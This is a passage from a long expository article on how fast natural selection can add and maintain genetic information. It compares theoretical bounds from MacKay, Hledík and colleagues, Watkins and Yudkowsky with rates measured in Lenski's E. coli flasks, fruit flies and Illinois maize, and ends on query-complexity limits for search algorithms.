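where the sum runs over genotypes *g*, *x*ᵍ is the share of the population with that genotype, and *w*ᵍ is its relative fitness, the expected number of offspring divided by the population's average. The brackets in ⟨*C*⟩ indicate an average over all the states the population might be in.

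If half the population breeds equally and the other half does not breed, *C* is exactly one bit. If half have 10% more offspring than the rest, *C* is 0.0016 bits. For a sexual population of 10,000, the limit is 20,000 bits per generation in the first case and 33 in the second. The first figure is 2*N*, in line with MacKay's ceiling.

The proof treats each generation as a series of draws. A sexual population of *N* has 2*N* places for parents to fill. Without selection, every individual has the same chance at each place. Selection gives fitter individuals a better chance, and *C* measures in bits how far the odds for one place depart from neutral. Since the draws are independent, the departures add up to *kNC*. The population can gain at most this much information, and it may gain much less, because some of selection's effect is on the route the population takes and doesn't show in where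 it ends up.

If no couple can have more than *n* offspring, the highest possible relative fitness is *n*/2, as in Worden's derivation, so *C* cannot exceed log₂(*n*/2). Worden treated this quantity as the most information a species can gain, but the newer bound allows a gain of up to *kN* bits for each unit of *C*.

### Why weak selection is cheaper

The information gained per unit of cost depends on how strongly selection acts on each gene. In the simplest case, a useful mutation starts as one copy in an asexual population of 100, and no other mutations interfere. By luck alone, it would have a 1% chance of taking over.

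At one extreme, only the mutation's carrier breeds. The mutation is then certain to take over in one generation, and the population gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The cost of selection is also 6.6, so the population gains one bit per unit of cost. The bound would allow a hundred times as much, but selection fills all 100 places by choosing the same parent each time.

If the advantage is about 0.4%, the probability of taking over rises from 1% to 1.5%. By the usual diffusion approximation, which treats changes in gene frequency as continuous, the gain averages about 0.0016 bits and the total cost is about 0.000016. That is nearly 100 bits per unit of cost, the most the bound allows for this population. Each draw is only slightly biased, and the small biases accumulate across many different draws instead of repeating each other.

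Kimura and Worden got one bit per unit of cost because they used deterministic equations, which leave out chance. Hledík and colleagues got the same result in the limit of strong selection. They also found that relaxing selection once a useful variant is common reduces the cost further, because the variant is then unlikely to disappear.

A single weakly selected gene adds almost no information, so a species needs very many of them to benefit from this efficiency. Watkins similarly says in his slides that sexual evolution has a much higher capacity than asexual evolution but needs "distributed genetic codes" to use it. Selection on individuals can still be strong when selection on each gene is weak. In MacKay's example, half the children die, but each good bit gives an advantage of only about 1%.

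The proof itself gives recombination little credit. *k* differs only by a factor of two between sexual and asexual species, and *N* appears in both cases. But asexual populations fall much further below the bound, because useful variants that arise in different lines of descent compete with each other. *Substitution load revisited* (2025) discusses an earlier formula for the rate at which new mutations take over such populations:

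2*s* ln(*Ns*)/ln²(*s*/*U*) per generation,

where *s* is the advantage of each mutation and *U* is the rate of useful mutations per individual. With a 1% advantage and one useful mutation per 100,000 births, a population of a million gets one takeover every 260 generations or so. A population of a billion gets one every 150.

Fruit of Preterition's blog post *Selection As Noisy Channel* gives a rougher estimate that also grows only with the logarithm of population size. It treats random drift as noise on a communication line and gets ½ log₂(1 + *NV*) bits per generation without recombination, where *N* is population size and *V* is the variance of log fitness. For 10,000 individuals whose fitness varies by about 20%, that is 4.4 bits, compared with roughly 300 under the proven bound. The author admits that the estimate rests on makeshift approximations.

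### A tenth of the human genome in a million generations

To show how much their bound permits, Hledík and colleagues apply it to numbers typical of humans. They take an effective population size of 10,000, meaning that random drift is as strong as in an ideal population of that size. They set *k* = 2 and ⟨*C*⟩ = 0.03, which gives 2 × 10,000 × 0.03, or 600 bits per generation. A million generations would then add 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the most that the human genome could hold. (They say this cost corresponds to a variance in fitness of 0.018, but their own formula for weak selection gives about 0.042, or a standard deviation of 20%.)

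They think it unlikely that this happened. Some of the selection was probably strong, and therefore gained information less efficiently. Selection may also have changed direction over time and undone earlier gains. They conclude that information can accumulate very fast "under the right conditions".

The limit of 600 bits per generation is mathematically sound, but a species with human mutation rates probably could not gain information at close to that rate for long, partly because mutations arise too slowly. When Hledík and colleagues simulated a single gene under continuing mutation, information built up over about 1/*μ* generations, where *μ* is the mutation rate. In mammals *μ* is about one in a hundred million per base, so this would take about 100 million generations, a hundred times longer than the million generations in their example. In a million generations, mutation and drift alone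 would replace only about 1% of the bases in the genome. Selection can speed up the useful replacements, but only by a modest factor if it is weak enough to gain information efficiently.

### What populations pay for information

Later work has also revised Haldane and Kimura's measure of cost, which is the fitness lost compared with an ideal type. In *The cost of information acquisition by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2022) tested Kimura's theory on the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and found that the populations violated it. They used strains with different mutations in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA.

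They instead use regret, a quantity from machine learning theory. A learner's regret is how much worse it did than if it had stuck throughout with the single option that turned out best. A population's regret is how much less it grew than its most successful lineage. The simplest bound on regret comes from that lineage's starting share. If the lineage starts as one ten-thousandth of the population, the whole population always ends up at least a ten-thousandth as large as it would have been if everyone had belonged to that lineage. The shortfall in growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, is therefore at most ln(10,000), or about 9.2.

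That is Haldane's figure for the same starting frequency, but here it is an upper limit rather than a fixed amount. The limit also holds when the environment changes unpredictably or when a type's success depends on how common it is, cases that Kimura's theory does not cover. McGee and colleagues prove general bounds of this kind and report that their bacteria stayed within them. McGee likewise concludes in a 2021 thesis, *Natural selection as the process of accumulating adaptive information*, that gaining information through selection unavoidably involves a loss of fitness.

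McGee and colleagues also say that selection is asymptotically optimal for the problem that evolving populations face, and that no other algorithm can consistently do better in general. This doesn't rule out computers searching faster, because the regret calculation only compares ways of shifting a population towards the best of the types it already has. It doesn't cover a programmer who can work out a better type and try it without waiting for it to arise by mutation.

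## How much information selection can keep against mutation

A species that gains information quickly may still be unable to hold much of it at once, because mutation keeps damaging sequences that already work. Yudkowsky relies mainly on this second limit, the complexity bound, to argue that evolution's total achievement need not exceed what people can do.

### One mutation, one death

In a population at equilibrium, selection removes harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them. A mutation that kills the embryo disappears at once, after one death. At the other extreme, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* describes a mutation that adds only 0.01% to the risk of dying, which can spread to about 10,000 people before one of them dies of it. Either way, each mutation causes one death on average, so protecting a minor DNA base takes as much selection as protecting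 a vital one. According to LessWrong, this means that if glasses make short sight less dangerous, more people will become short-sighted until the total harm is back where it started.

The principle goes back to Haldane and the geneticist Hermann Muller. If harmful mutations act independently and each offspring receives *U* new ones on average, the average fitness is *e*^(−*U*) times that of an individual without any. A species that can survive losing half its offspring can therefore tolerate *U* = ln 2, or 0.69. With *n* sites that matter and a mutation rate of *μ* per site, *U* is *nμ*, so the species can maintain about 0.69/*μ* sites.

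The chemist Manfred Eigen reached the same figure while studying the origin of life. A copy of a genome with *n* sites is free of errors with probability *e*^(−*nμ*). If half the copies die, selection can keep the perfect sequence common only if more than half the copies are perfect, which again requires *n* < 0.69/*μ*. In a longer genome, errors build up faster than selection can remove them. Eigen called this an error catastrophe, and the length at which it begins is the error threshold. An early molecule that miscopied one site in a hundred could have kept only about 69 sites.

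Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to mammals. Using his figure of one bit of selection per generation and the mammalian error rate of 10⁻⁸ per base, he estimated that selection can maintain roughly 10⁸ bases against mutation, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base. On this estimate, about 97% of the human genome has to be junk. He took the Human Genome Project's count of about 25,000 genes as confirmation, since that many genes and their regulatory regions fit easily into 10⁸ bases.

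### Why the simulation disagreed

Yudkowsky then checked the result with a short program that simulates a sexual population breeding as in MacKay's model. The population held more information than his argument allowed. Wei Dai rewrote the program in a faster language and found that the amount grew as 1/*μ*² instead of 1/*μ*.

LessWrong's summary locates the mistake in an unstated step. Even if each mutation leads to one death, a single death can remove many mutations, because the individuals that lose the competition tend to carry more of them. The size of the effect follows from a short calculation:

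1. Suppose the children carry *m* harmful mutations each on average. When recombination shuffles the mutations freely, the standard deviation between children is about √*m*.
2. If the half with the most mutations die, the dead carry about 1.6√*m* more mutations than the survivors. Their removal lowers the average by 0.8√*m*. (LessWrong rounds both figures to √*m*.)
3. At equilibrium this reduction equals the number of new mutations per child, which is *μG* for a genome of *G* sites. So *m* = (*μG*/0.8)².

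In a genome of 10,000 sites with a mutation rate of one in a thousand per site, each child gets ten new mutations. Eigen's threshold would allow only 690 sites at this rate, yet the formula gives an average of 156 harmful mutations per child, so more than 98% of the sites are still good. Every two children add twenty new mutations to the population, and the death of one of them removes twenty. Two-parent mating shuffles less thoroughly than step 1 assumes, but this raises the average only to about 250, according to the recombination formula in the previous section.

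The share of damaged sites is *m*/*G*, or about 1.6*μ*²*G*. If the mutation rate halves, a genome can therefore be four times as long with the same share of damaged sites. This is Wei Dai's inverse-square relation. For a genome of three billion bases, all of which matter, the formula gives about 1,400 harmful mutations per copy at the mammalian error rate, or one base in two million.

This means only that the mutation rate doesn't rule out the whole human genome being meaningful. The calculation also heavily favours selection, since it assumes that every mutation is equally harmful and that the children with the most mutations always die, whereas in nature many deaths are accidents.

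Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure and asked readers not to cite the calculation. He still accepted the biologist George Williams's older argument that species reached their limit of complexity long ago, and he saw no reason to think that dogs are more complex than dinosaurs. He also thought the small number of genes would be hard to explain if all three billion bases were meaningful. These are reasonable observations about what evolution has produced, but they don't establish a limit on what it could maintain.

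### The load on human beings

Biologists have used similar arithmetic to estimate how much human DNA is functional. *The Case for Junk DNA* starts with an estimate of 70 to 150 new mutations per person. If people can tolerate only one harmful mutation per generation, at most about 1% of the genome can depend on its exact sequence. Later models suggested that people sustain between 2.1 and 10 harmful mutations per generation, which raises the limit to about 10%.

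Even the lower end of that range looks impossible under the classical formula. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* applies it to an estimate of 2.2 harmful mutations per person. Average fitness would be *e*^(−2.2), or 0.11, so 89% of offspring would die and each woman would need about eighteen children to keep the population steady. Humans don't have that many children, so the formula must leave something out.

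Like Haldane's count of deaths, it leaves out competition, because it measures everyone against a hypothetical ideal individual instead of their actual rivals. According to *The disparity mutagenesis model predicts rescue of living things from catastrophic errors*, Lesecque and colleagues simulated selection among rivals and found that even 10 to 100 harmful mutations per person per generation did not drive humans extinct.

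The remaining constraint is how many more offspring than average the fittest individuals would need to have. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, calculate that the variance of log fitness at equilibrium is *nμs*, where *n* is the number of functional sites, *μ* is the rate of harmful mutation per site and *s* is the fraction by which each mutation lowers fitness. If every base were functional, each birth would add about 60 harmful mutations. If each mutation lowered fitness by 0.1%, an individual three standard deviations above the average would need about twice the average number of offspring, which is quite possible. If each lowered it by 1%, the same individual would need seven or eight times the average. So the load argument rules out a fully functional genome only if typical mutations do more than slight harm.

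### Selective breeding as a way to send messages

In the LessWrong argument, information is measured by counting good sites, but a more careful definition supports the same inverse square. In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008), Watkins imagines a geneticist, Alice, in a prison cell. She can send messages to her colleague Bob only by selectively breeding fruit flies she catches, over many generations. On an agreed day she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its DNA. The channel capacity is the most information she can reliably send this way, and it depends on how many distinguishable varieties of fly she can produce by selection alone.

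Bob is allowed to catch only one fly because each individual must carry the instructions for building an animal. If he could catch many, Alice could encode a message in the mix of types within a single generation, but no individual fly would carry much of it.

In Watkins's model a genome is a string of *G* bits, and Alice breeds from the half that best match a target string of her choice. In the sexual version, each bit of a child comes from a randomly chosen parent out of the whole breeding population, which shuffles the genes completely. For a large population at equilibrium, the share of bits that match the target is

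*p* = ½ + 1/(2√(2π*Gμ*² + 1)),

and the capacity is at least *G* times the information per bit at that share. For a mutation rate of one in a thousand, this gives:

| Genome length in bits | Share matching the target | Information kept, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98.5% | 8,900 |
| 100,000 | 89% | 51,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 69% | 101,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 56% | 113,000 |

The longest genomes hold the most information, even though nearly half their bits are wrong, because they have so many bits that are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The total information levels off at about 0.115/*μ*², or 115,000 bits here. Watkins compares such genomes to error-correcting codes, which spread a message over many unreliable symbols.

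Asexual breeding can keep far less information. Even if Alice breeds only from the best fly in each generation, the capacity is of the order of log(*N*)/*μ*, where *N* is the population size. With 500 flies and the same mutation rate, that is roughly 9,000 bits. By the same rough formula, an asexual population would need about 4 × 10³⁴ members to match the sexual limit, thousands of times more than all the bacteria and similar cells on Earth. Eigen's threshold is therefore much more relevant to asexual organisms than to mammals.

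Watkins also simulated populations of 500 with ordinary two-parent mating, mutation rates from 0.1 to 0.001, and genomes of up to a million bits. The sexual populations had a large advantage at low mutation rates, although their capacity was somewhat lower than with complete shuffling.

The theory has two limitations. A population needs more than about 1/(4*μ*) members to approach the sexual limit, or 25 million for mammals. The organism must also be able to use information spread so thinly. Watkins accepts that basic cell machinery needs exact sequences and so remains subject to Eigen's threshold, but thinks gene regulation and development might tolerate a diffuse code. He leaves open whether evolution produces such codes. For genetic algorithms, he suggests genomes so long that the population never settles on a single sequence, but he doesn't know how to design a suitable encoding.

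### What it costs to keep a bit

In Watkins's model, half the population dies in every generation. Hledík and colleagues instead ask how much information a population can keep for each unit of the cost of selection. They have no general upper bound on this amount, as they do for the rate of gain, but they solve the case of one gene with two variants.

Strong selection on the gene removes every harmful copy soon after it arises. The population then keeps about ln 2/*μ* bits per unit of cost, the classical limit again. At the mammalian mutation rate, this is 69 million bits, or about 9 megabytes.

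If selection is weak, the population keeps up to

*N*/[*μ*(1 + 4*Nμ*)] bits per unit of cost.

When mutations are rare, a small advantage *s* raises the better variant's average frequency above one half by about *Ns*/2. This amounts to *N*²*s*²/(2 ln 2) bits of information, at a cost of *Nμs*²/(2 ln 2), so the ratio of information to cost is *N*/*μ*, which doesn't depend on *s*. The cost is low because the whole population has the same variant most of the time, leaving no differences in fitness for selection to act on. The information is in which variant the population usually has. For very large populations the ratio becomes 1/(4*μ*²), the same inverse-square dependence on *μ* that Watkins found.

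Hledík and colleagues then simulated 1,000 such genes together in a population of 40 individuals, with the genes recombining freely. Each good variant raised fitness by 1%, and each gene mutated once in 2,000 copies. The genomes started at random, with about 500 good variants each. The program let the population settle for 5,000 generations, then recorded the number of good variants for another 200,000.

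The population held 88 bits at an average cost of 0.0012 bits per generation, which corresponds to a standard deviation in fitness of about 4%. Each gene contributed only 0.088 bits, so the better variant was present about two-thirds of the time. Under the classical limit, the same cost would have maintained fewer than two bits. The population achieved 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the theoretical maximum of 74,000.

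In a larger simulation with 10,000 genes, the genes behaved almost as if they were independent under weak selection with recombination. This efficiency declined once the cost reached about 0.1, when chance associations between genes began to interfere with selection. Extremely strong selection kept less information than moderate selection because it eliminated useful variation at other genes. Without recombination, the population kept less information at every cost.

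For an effective population of 10,000 and the mammalian mutation rate, the weak-selection formula gives 10¹² bits per unit of cost. A cost of 0.03 would maintain five times as much information as the human genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues conclude that genome length or some other factor probably limits real species more than this formula does. Some genes are under strong selection, which maintains less information per unit of cost, and linkage (neighbouring genes being inherited together) and epistasis can make information harder to maintain.

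### How much of the human genome selection protects

Biologists can estimate how much of the genome selection protects by comparing species. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for unusually long stretches of DNA that have stayed free of insertions and deletions in mammals. Insertions and deletions should accumulate at random in DNA that does nothing, so an excess of long intact stretches suggests that selection has removed these mutations. The team estimates that selection currently protects 8.2% of the human genome (range 7.1% to 9.2%, or 220 to 286 million bases).

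Much of this DNA has gained or lost its function fairly recently. Only 2.2% of the genome has stayed under selection in both humans and mice since the two lines separated. Protein-coding sequences are very stable, but half of the noncoding sequence under selection turns over in about 130 million years of evolution, counting both lines of descent. The 8.2% is therefore an extrapolation to the present from comparisons of many pairs of species that assumes the total amount of functional DNA stays constant.

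A newer analysis of 240 mammals by Christmas and colleagues gives at least 332 million bases. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, puts this at 11.6% of the 2.85 billion bases analysed and notes that it is about a third higher than the earlier estimate, which he co-authored. He cautions that the method did not account for known differences in mutation rate along the genome.

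Both estimates are only two or three times Yudkowsky's 100 million bases. They are far below the 80% of the genome that the ENCODE project classed as functional based on biochemical activity. Such activity can occur in DNA that does not affect fitness.

The 332 million protected bases would hold 83 megabytes at two bits each, but many hold less because other sequences would work equally well. Several three-base codes can specify the same component of a protein, for example, and the sites where regulatory proteins attach can often vary in both sequence and position. The insertion-and-deletion method also counts whole stretches, even if selection doesn't favour a particular base at every position. In the newer analysis, Christmas and colleagues could identify only about a third of the protected sequence base by base.

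The estimate could also be too low. A base under selection as weak as in the 1,000-gene simulation would change only about 10% more slowly than one under no selection, so comparisons between species could easily miss it. If the remaining 2.5 billion bases each held 0.088 bits, they would add about 28 megabytes. This is only an illustration, because no one knows how much of this DNA is under weak selection. Hledík and colleagues say that estimating the information in any real organism's genome will take further work.

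## Rates of adaptation measured in populations

The previous sections described limits on how fast selection could add information to a genome. The most complete measurements of how fast it actually does so come from bacteria that biologists have kept evolving in the laboratory since 1988.

### Lenski's twelve flasks

The microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain in 1988. Each day, researchers transfer 0.1 millilitres of every culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, in about 6.6 generations, until they run out of glucose at around 500 million cells per flask. The next transfer discards 99% of them. Lenski writes in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that he first planned to stop at 2,000 generations. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli*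 that the team froze samples from generation 82,500 in November 2025.

These bacteria cannot exchange genes, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, so new mutations supply all the variation. The experiment therefore tests the asexual case, where the one-bit argument is strongest. Mutations are still plentiful. The project's website, *The Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, gives the ancestor's mutation rate as about one in ten billion per base per generation. At that rate, a flask produces about 250,000 mutations a day, and each possible single-base change should occur about once every two months, though most mutations are lost at the next transfer.

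Fitness in this experiment means how fast the evolved bacteria grow relative to a reference strain in the same flask. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to 50,000 generations of such measurements. One levels off at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness. The other never levels off:

*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

where *w* is fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. This gives 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.46 after 10,000 and 1.72 after 60,000.

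*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then used more than 1,100 new competitions to test which curve better predicted the next 10,000 generations. It covered nine of the populations, because the other three had changed too much for the standard test. Fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while the curve with a ceiling predicted 1.3% and the curve without one predicted 3.9%. A later reanalysis, *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, also finds that the curve without a ceiling fits better when fitness is measured per generation. So the bacteria are still improving, but much more slowly than at the start.

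### From mutations to bits

A fitness gain such as 5% can be roughly converted to bits by counting the bits needed to specify each useful mutation that took over the population. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million bases, and each could change to any of three others, so there are about 13.8 million possible single-base mutations. Specifying one takes log₂(13.8 million), or about 24 bits.

Lenski's team estimated from the steps in the fitness measurements that useful mutations had taken over about 3.7 times per population in the first 2,000 generations. Later sequencing revealed about 7.5 mutations per population over the same period, and Lenski says there is compelling evidence that many were beneficial. At 24 bits each, these counts give 0.04 and 0.09 bits per generation. *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti,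 Lenski and Barrick, 2015) reports on 42 mutations tracked through the first 20,000 generations of a single population. If all 42 were useful and took over, the rate was 0.05 bits per generation.

Each flask produced about 1.5 × 10¹¹ cells in those first 2,000 generations, so its population gained roughly one bit per billion evaluations, counting each birth as one evaluation.

The figure of 24 bits is close to what the definitions in earlier sections give. By Kimura's formula, a mutation that starts in one of the five million transferred cells adds 22 bits when it takes over. Hledík and colleagues' measure depends on how likely the same mutation was to take over without selection. In 2,000 generations that probability is about one in 15 million, so if selection makes the outcome certain, the gain is 24 bits. The match is partly luck, since Kimura's figure depends on population size and Hledík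 and colleagues' figure depends on how long the experiment has run.

All these figures assume that only one particular mutation would have worked. If any of a thousand mutations would have worked, for example because the bacteria benefit from losing a gene and there are many ways to break it, the gain is only 14 bits. The twelve flasks all began from the same starting point, so they provide the repeated runs that the definition used by Hledík and colleagues requires. The more often different flasks acquire different mutations, the fewer bits each mutation adds.

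The count may also include mutations that had no effect on fitness. Alexa Morton (2024), in *Ara+3: The Red Scare*, describes a case from when she managed the experiment's daily transfers. At generation 80,000, one colony in about a hundred from one population grew red instead of white. By generation 80,500 about half were red, and by 80,767 all 54 were. A single-base change caused the color, and it has no effect on fitness in the flask. Morton concludes that it must have spread because the same cells carried a useful mutation elsewhere in their genome. The conversion would count 24 bits for this neutral mutation. The overcount is largest in populations whose mutation rate has risen, as it has in this one, because they pick up many more such mutations.

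However, a count of completed takeovers leaves out beneficial mutations that are still competing. Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced all twelve populations every 500 generations. They found rapid adaptation throughout, usually with several beneficial mutations competing at once. Many of these are outcompeted by better ones and leave nothing in the genome, so the count understates the amount of selection more than it understates the information gained. It also omits selection that only maintains existing information by removing harmful mutations.

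### Fruit flies

Biologists can estimate past rates of adaptation in sexual species by comparing DNA, although nobody has observed such a species for 80,000 generations. The usual method compares mutations that alter a protein with silent mutations, which do not. If all the surviving protein-altering mutations are neutral, the ratio of protein-altering to silent differences should be the same between species as within one. A higher ratio between species suggests that selection favoured some of the protein changes. *Detecting positive selection in the genome* reports that early studies attributed up to about 40% of protein changes in fruit flies to positive selection. Estimates for humans were much lower, and some could not be distinguished from zero.

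*Global adaptation complicates the interpretation of genome scans for local adaptation* combines several estimates for the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* to turn such a share into a rate. The species split from a close relative about 14 million generations ago. Since then it has changed at 0.67% of the 15 million sites where a mutation alters a protein, and selection drove about half of those changes. That makes 50,000 useful changes, or one every 280 generations, which is close to Haldane's 1957 guess of one every 300.

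Other estimates vary widely. *High Rate of Recent Transposable Element–Induced Adaptation in Drosophila melanogaster* cites one useful protein change every 450 to 900 generations, and one useful change every 70 to 520 generations in DNA that doesn't code for proteins. Another method gives one every 3,000 generations. A fruit fly's genome has very roughly 140 million bases, so specifying a mutation takes about 29 bits. The slowest of these rates is therefore 0.01 bits per generation, while the fastest protein and non-coding rates add up to 0.5 bits per generation.

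Even the number of generations is uncertain. According to *Timing and Pattern of Early Diversification in Drosophilidae (Diptera)*, researchers often assume ten or fifteen generations a year, but there may be only a few where seasons interrupt breeding. If an estimate is based on a date in years and assumes ten generations a year when there were actually three, the true gain per generation was more than three times the estimate, which would put the top of the range at about 1.7 bits.

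*Adaptive Evolution Is Substantially Impeded by Hill–Robertson Interference in Drosophila* finds that fruit fly proteins adapt faster in parts of the genome where recombination is more frequent. It estimates that flies have lost at least 27% of their beneficial changes to interference between linked genes. The loss is about 17% for genes with low mutation rates in regions with few genes, and 60% for genes with high mutation rates in regions with many.

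This supports the view that recombination lets useful variants spread at the same time. Under the strict limit, variants should instead compete wherever they are in the genome, because they all share a limited number of deaths. But the study compared genes with each other, so it could have missed competition that slowed them all equally.

Counts of completed changes have a further weakness in sexual species, where selection can change the frequencies of thousands of variants by a few percent each without driving any of them to fixation. In the models with recombination, populations gain information most efficiently in this way, and a comparison of species would miss almost all of that gain.

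### Maize

Selective breeding provides better examples of many genes changing at once. Since 1896, breeders in Illinois have selected separate lines of maize for high and low oil and for high and low protein. According to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, the starting population had 4 to 6% oil, and after a hundred generations the high line had 20% and the low line 1%. Protein went from 8 to 12% in the starting population to 32% in the high line and 4% in the low line.

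*Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* describes a cross between the high-oil and low-oil lines at generation 70. At least 50 places in the genome contributed to the difference between the lines, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. The conversion to bits is different here because many of the variants were probably already present in 1896, and selection only had to make them common. If each favoured variant started at a frequency of one half and spread to the whole line, it added one bit by Kimura's formula, so the high line gained 50 bits in 70 generations, or 0.7 bits per generation. If each started at a frequency of one in ten, it added 3.3 bits, and the rate was 2.4 bits per generation.

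Chance also changes gene frequencies in a small breeding population and may account for some apparent gains. *Genes and genetics belong to maize haploid induction* cites one study in which 49 genetic markers had changed as expected under selection, and another in which chance could largely explain the differences at six genes. However, 50 genes is a minimum, since a cross of this kind can miss genes with small effects.

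### The observed rates beside the limits

The strict limit is one bit per generation only for species in which selection can remove half the population each generation. In the flasks, discarding 99% of the cells each day gives a limit of log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, over 6.6 generations, which is about one bit per generation. A fruit fly can lay several hundred eggs, and with 400 eggs Worden's formula allows log₂(200), or 7.6 bits per generation. If maize breeders keep the best fifth of the ears, the limit is log₂(5), or 2.3 bits per generation.

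| Population | Useful changes | Bits per change | Bits per generation | Strict limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, first 2,000 generations | 3.7 to 7.5 in total | 24 | 0.04 to 0.09 | about 1 |
| Fruit flies, protein changes | one per 280 to 900 generations | 29 | 0.03 to 0.10 | 7.6 |
| Fruit flies, other DNA | one per 70 to 520 generations | 29 | 0.06 to 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Maize, high-oil line | at least 50 in 70 generations | 1 to 3.3 | 0.7 to 2.4 | 2.3 |

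The bacteria and, on most estimates, the flies gain well under one bit per generation, while the maize gains about one. None clearly exceeds its own strict limit, so these observations don't refute Worden or Yudkowsky, or the looser bounds. For a flask of five million cells, half of which grow 6% faster than the rest, the bound proved by Hledík and colleagues is about 1,500 bits per generation. The bacteria gain thousands of times less than that, as expected for an asexual population.

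The maize data come closest to distinguishing the theories. In MacKay's model, 50 genes of equal effect would reach perfection in about 18 generations, yet the high-oil line was still improving after a hundred. For improvement to last a hundred generations, the model must include about 1,600 genes, and the gain is then 16 bits per generation, far above the strict limit. This suggests that the maize may have exceeded the limit, but weaker selection on each gene or linkage between genes would also prolong the response. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* adds that new mutations may have supplied some of the later variation.

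### Why a slow gain does not prove a low limit

A population can gain information slowly simply because it has little information left to gain, as the *E. coli* experiment shows. The slow pace of observed evolution, which Yudkowsky took as support for the one-bit limit, may therefore have a different cause.

Fitness rose 26% in the first 2,000 generations over 3.7 takeovers, an average of about 6% per takeover. A mutant that grows 6% faster than its rivals completes 1.06 doublings for each of theirs, so by Kimura's measure it gains 0.06 bits per generation while it is rare. It needs about 370 generations to go from one cell in five million to half the population. To gain a full bit per generation, it would have to double twice while its rivals doubled once. The bacteria evidently had no such mutation, so their observed rate reflects the size of the improvements available to them rather than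 the theoretical maximum.

Those improvements have since become rarer. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, measured the effect of inserting DNA into every gene in bacteria from across 50,000 generations of the experiment. The share of harmful insertions hardly changed, but the share of beneficial ones declined sharply. If a typical useful mutation now gives an advantage of 1%, its spread adds only 0.01 bits per generation, although selection works as it did in 1988. The environment is also very simple, a flask of glucose at a constant 37°C, and bacteria that have lived in it for 80,000 generations may have little left to adapt to.

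The low-oil maize is an even clearer case. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* says that this line stopped changing at almost 0% oil, since oil content cannot fall below zero. Its measured rate of adaptation at that point would have been zero. Yet when breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, the low lines responded quickly, according to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*. They still had genetic variation that selection could act on once oil content had room to change.

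A decisive test would need a large sexual population in a new environment, with thousands of useful variants already common, because MacKay's model and the strict limit differ most under those conditions. Biologists can now sequence a population often enough to follow that many variants. But selection would change the frequency of each variant only slightly, so biologists would need many replicate populations to distinguish the effects of selection from chance.

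## What a search algorithm can learn from fitness scores alone

The argument for one bit per generation depends partly on constraints that a genetic algorithm doesn't have. A program doesn't have to keep a species alive, so it can discard 999 of every 1,000 candidates and copy the remaining one any number of times. It can also store every failed candidate, set its population size and mutation rate, and choose what to try next.

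The argument's limit on how much information a single test can provide also applies to programs. A program can learn at most log₂ *k* bits from a test with *k* possible outcomes, because the test only sorts the possibilities into *k* groups. MacKay's limit of about 2*N* bits for choosing *N* survivors among 2*N* children is an example of this rule. The most a program can learn from each evaluation therefore depends on how many different results the evaluation can report.

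### A hidden string of 1,000 bits

Suppose a program has to find a hidden string of 1,000 zeros and ones. It can submit any string, and it gets back the number of correct positions. This score is the additive fitness in MacKay's model. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys what mathematicians have proved about this and similar problems. Following a 2006 paper by Droste, Jansen and Wegener, researchers in this field count only the strings a program submits, not the computation it does between submissions.

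There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the program needs 1,000 bits of information to identify the right one. A score has 1,001 possible values and provides at most log₂ 1,001, or 9.97 bits. The program therefore needs at least 100 evaluations on average. Most scores provide less than the maximum, because a random guess nearly always scores close to 500. The first score provides about six bits.

The mathematicians Erdős and Rényi showed in the 1960s how to get fairly close to this limit. Their method submits random strings, keeps all the scores, and then works out which hidden string fits them all. If two guesses differ in ten places and the second scores four points higher, then seven of the ten changes were right and three were wrong. That leaves 120 of the 1,024 possibilities for those ten bits, and many overlapping comparisons of this kind eventually leave only one string. Erdős and Rényi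 needed about 3.2*n*/log₂ *n* guesses for a string of *n* bits, or 320 here. Others soon reduced this to 2*n*/log₂ *n*, or 200. (These formulas are exact only for very long strings.)

Such a method relies on the programmer's knowledge that the score counts correct bits. It may also need a great deal of computing. In Doerr's example, a program has to find the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other. For 100 points, it can test every pair in 4,950 evaluations and submit the answer as evaluation 4,951, but no one knows a fast way to compute that answer from the links. Fast methods do exist for the hidden string, so using few evaluations there really reduces the total work.

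### Better or worse

Many evolutionary programs use only which of two candidates scored higher. A comparison with two outcomes carries at most one bit, so finding the string takes at least about 1,000 comparisons. *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms* (Teytaud and Gelly, 2006) proves this for all programs that learn only from comparisons. After *c* comparisons, such a program can reach at most 2*ᶜ* different conclusions, and it needs a different one for each possible answer. Even to find the string half the time, it needs 999 comparisons.

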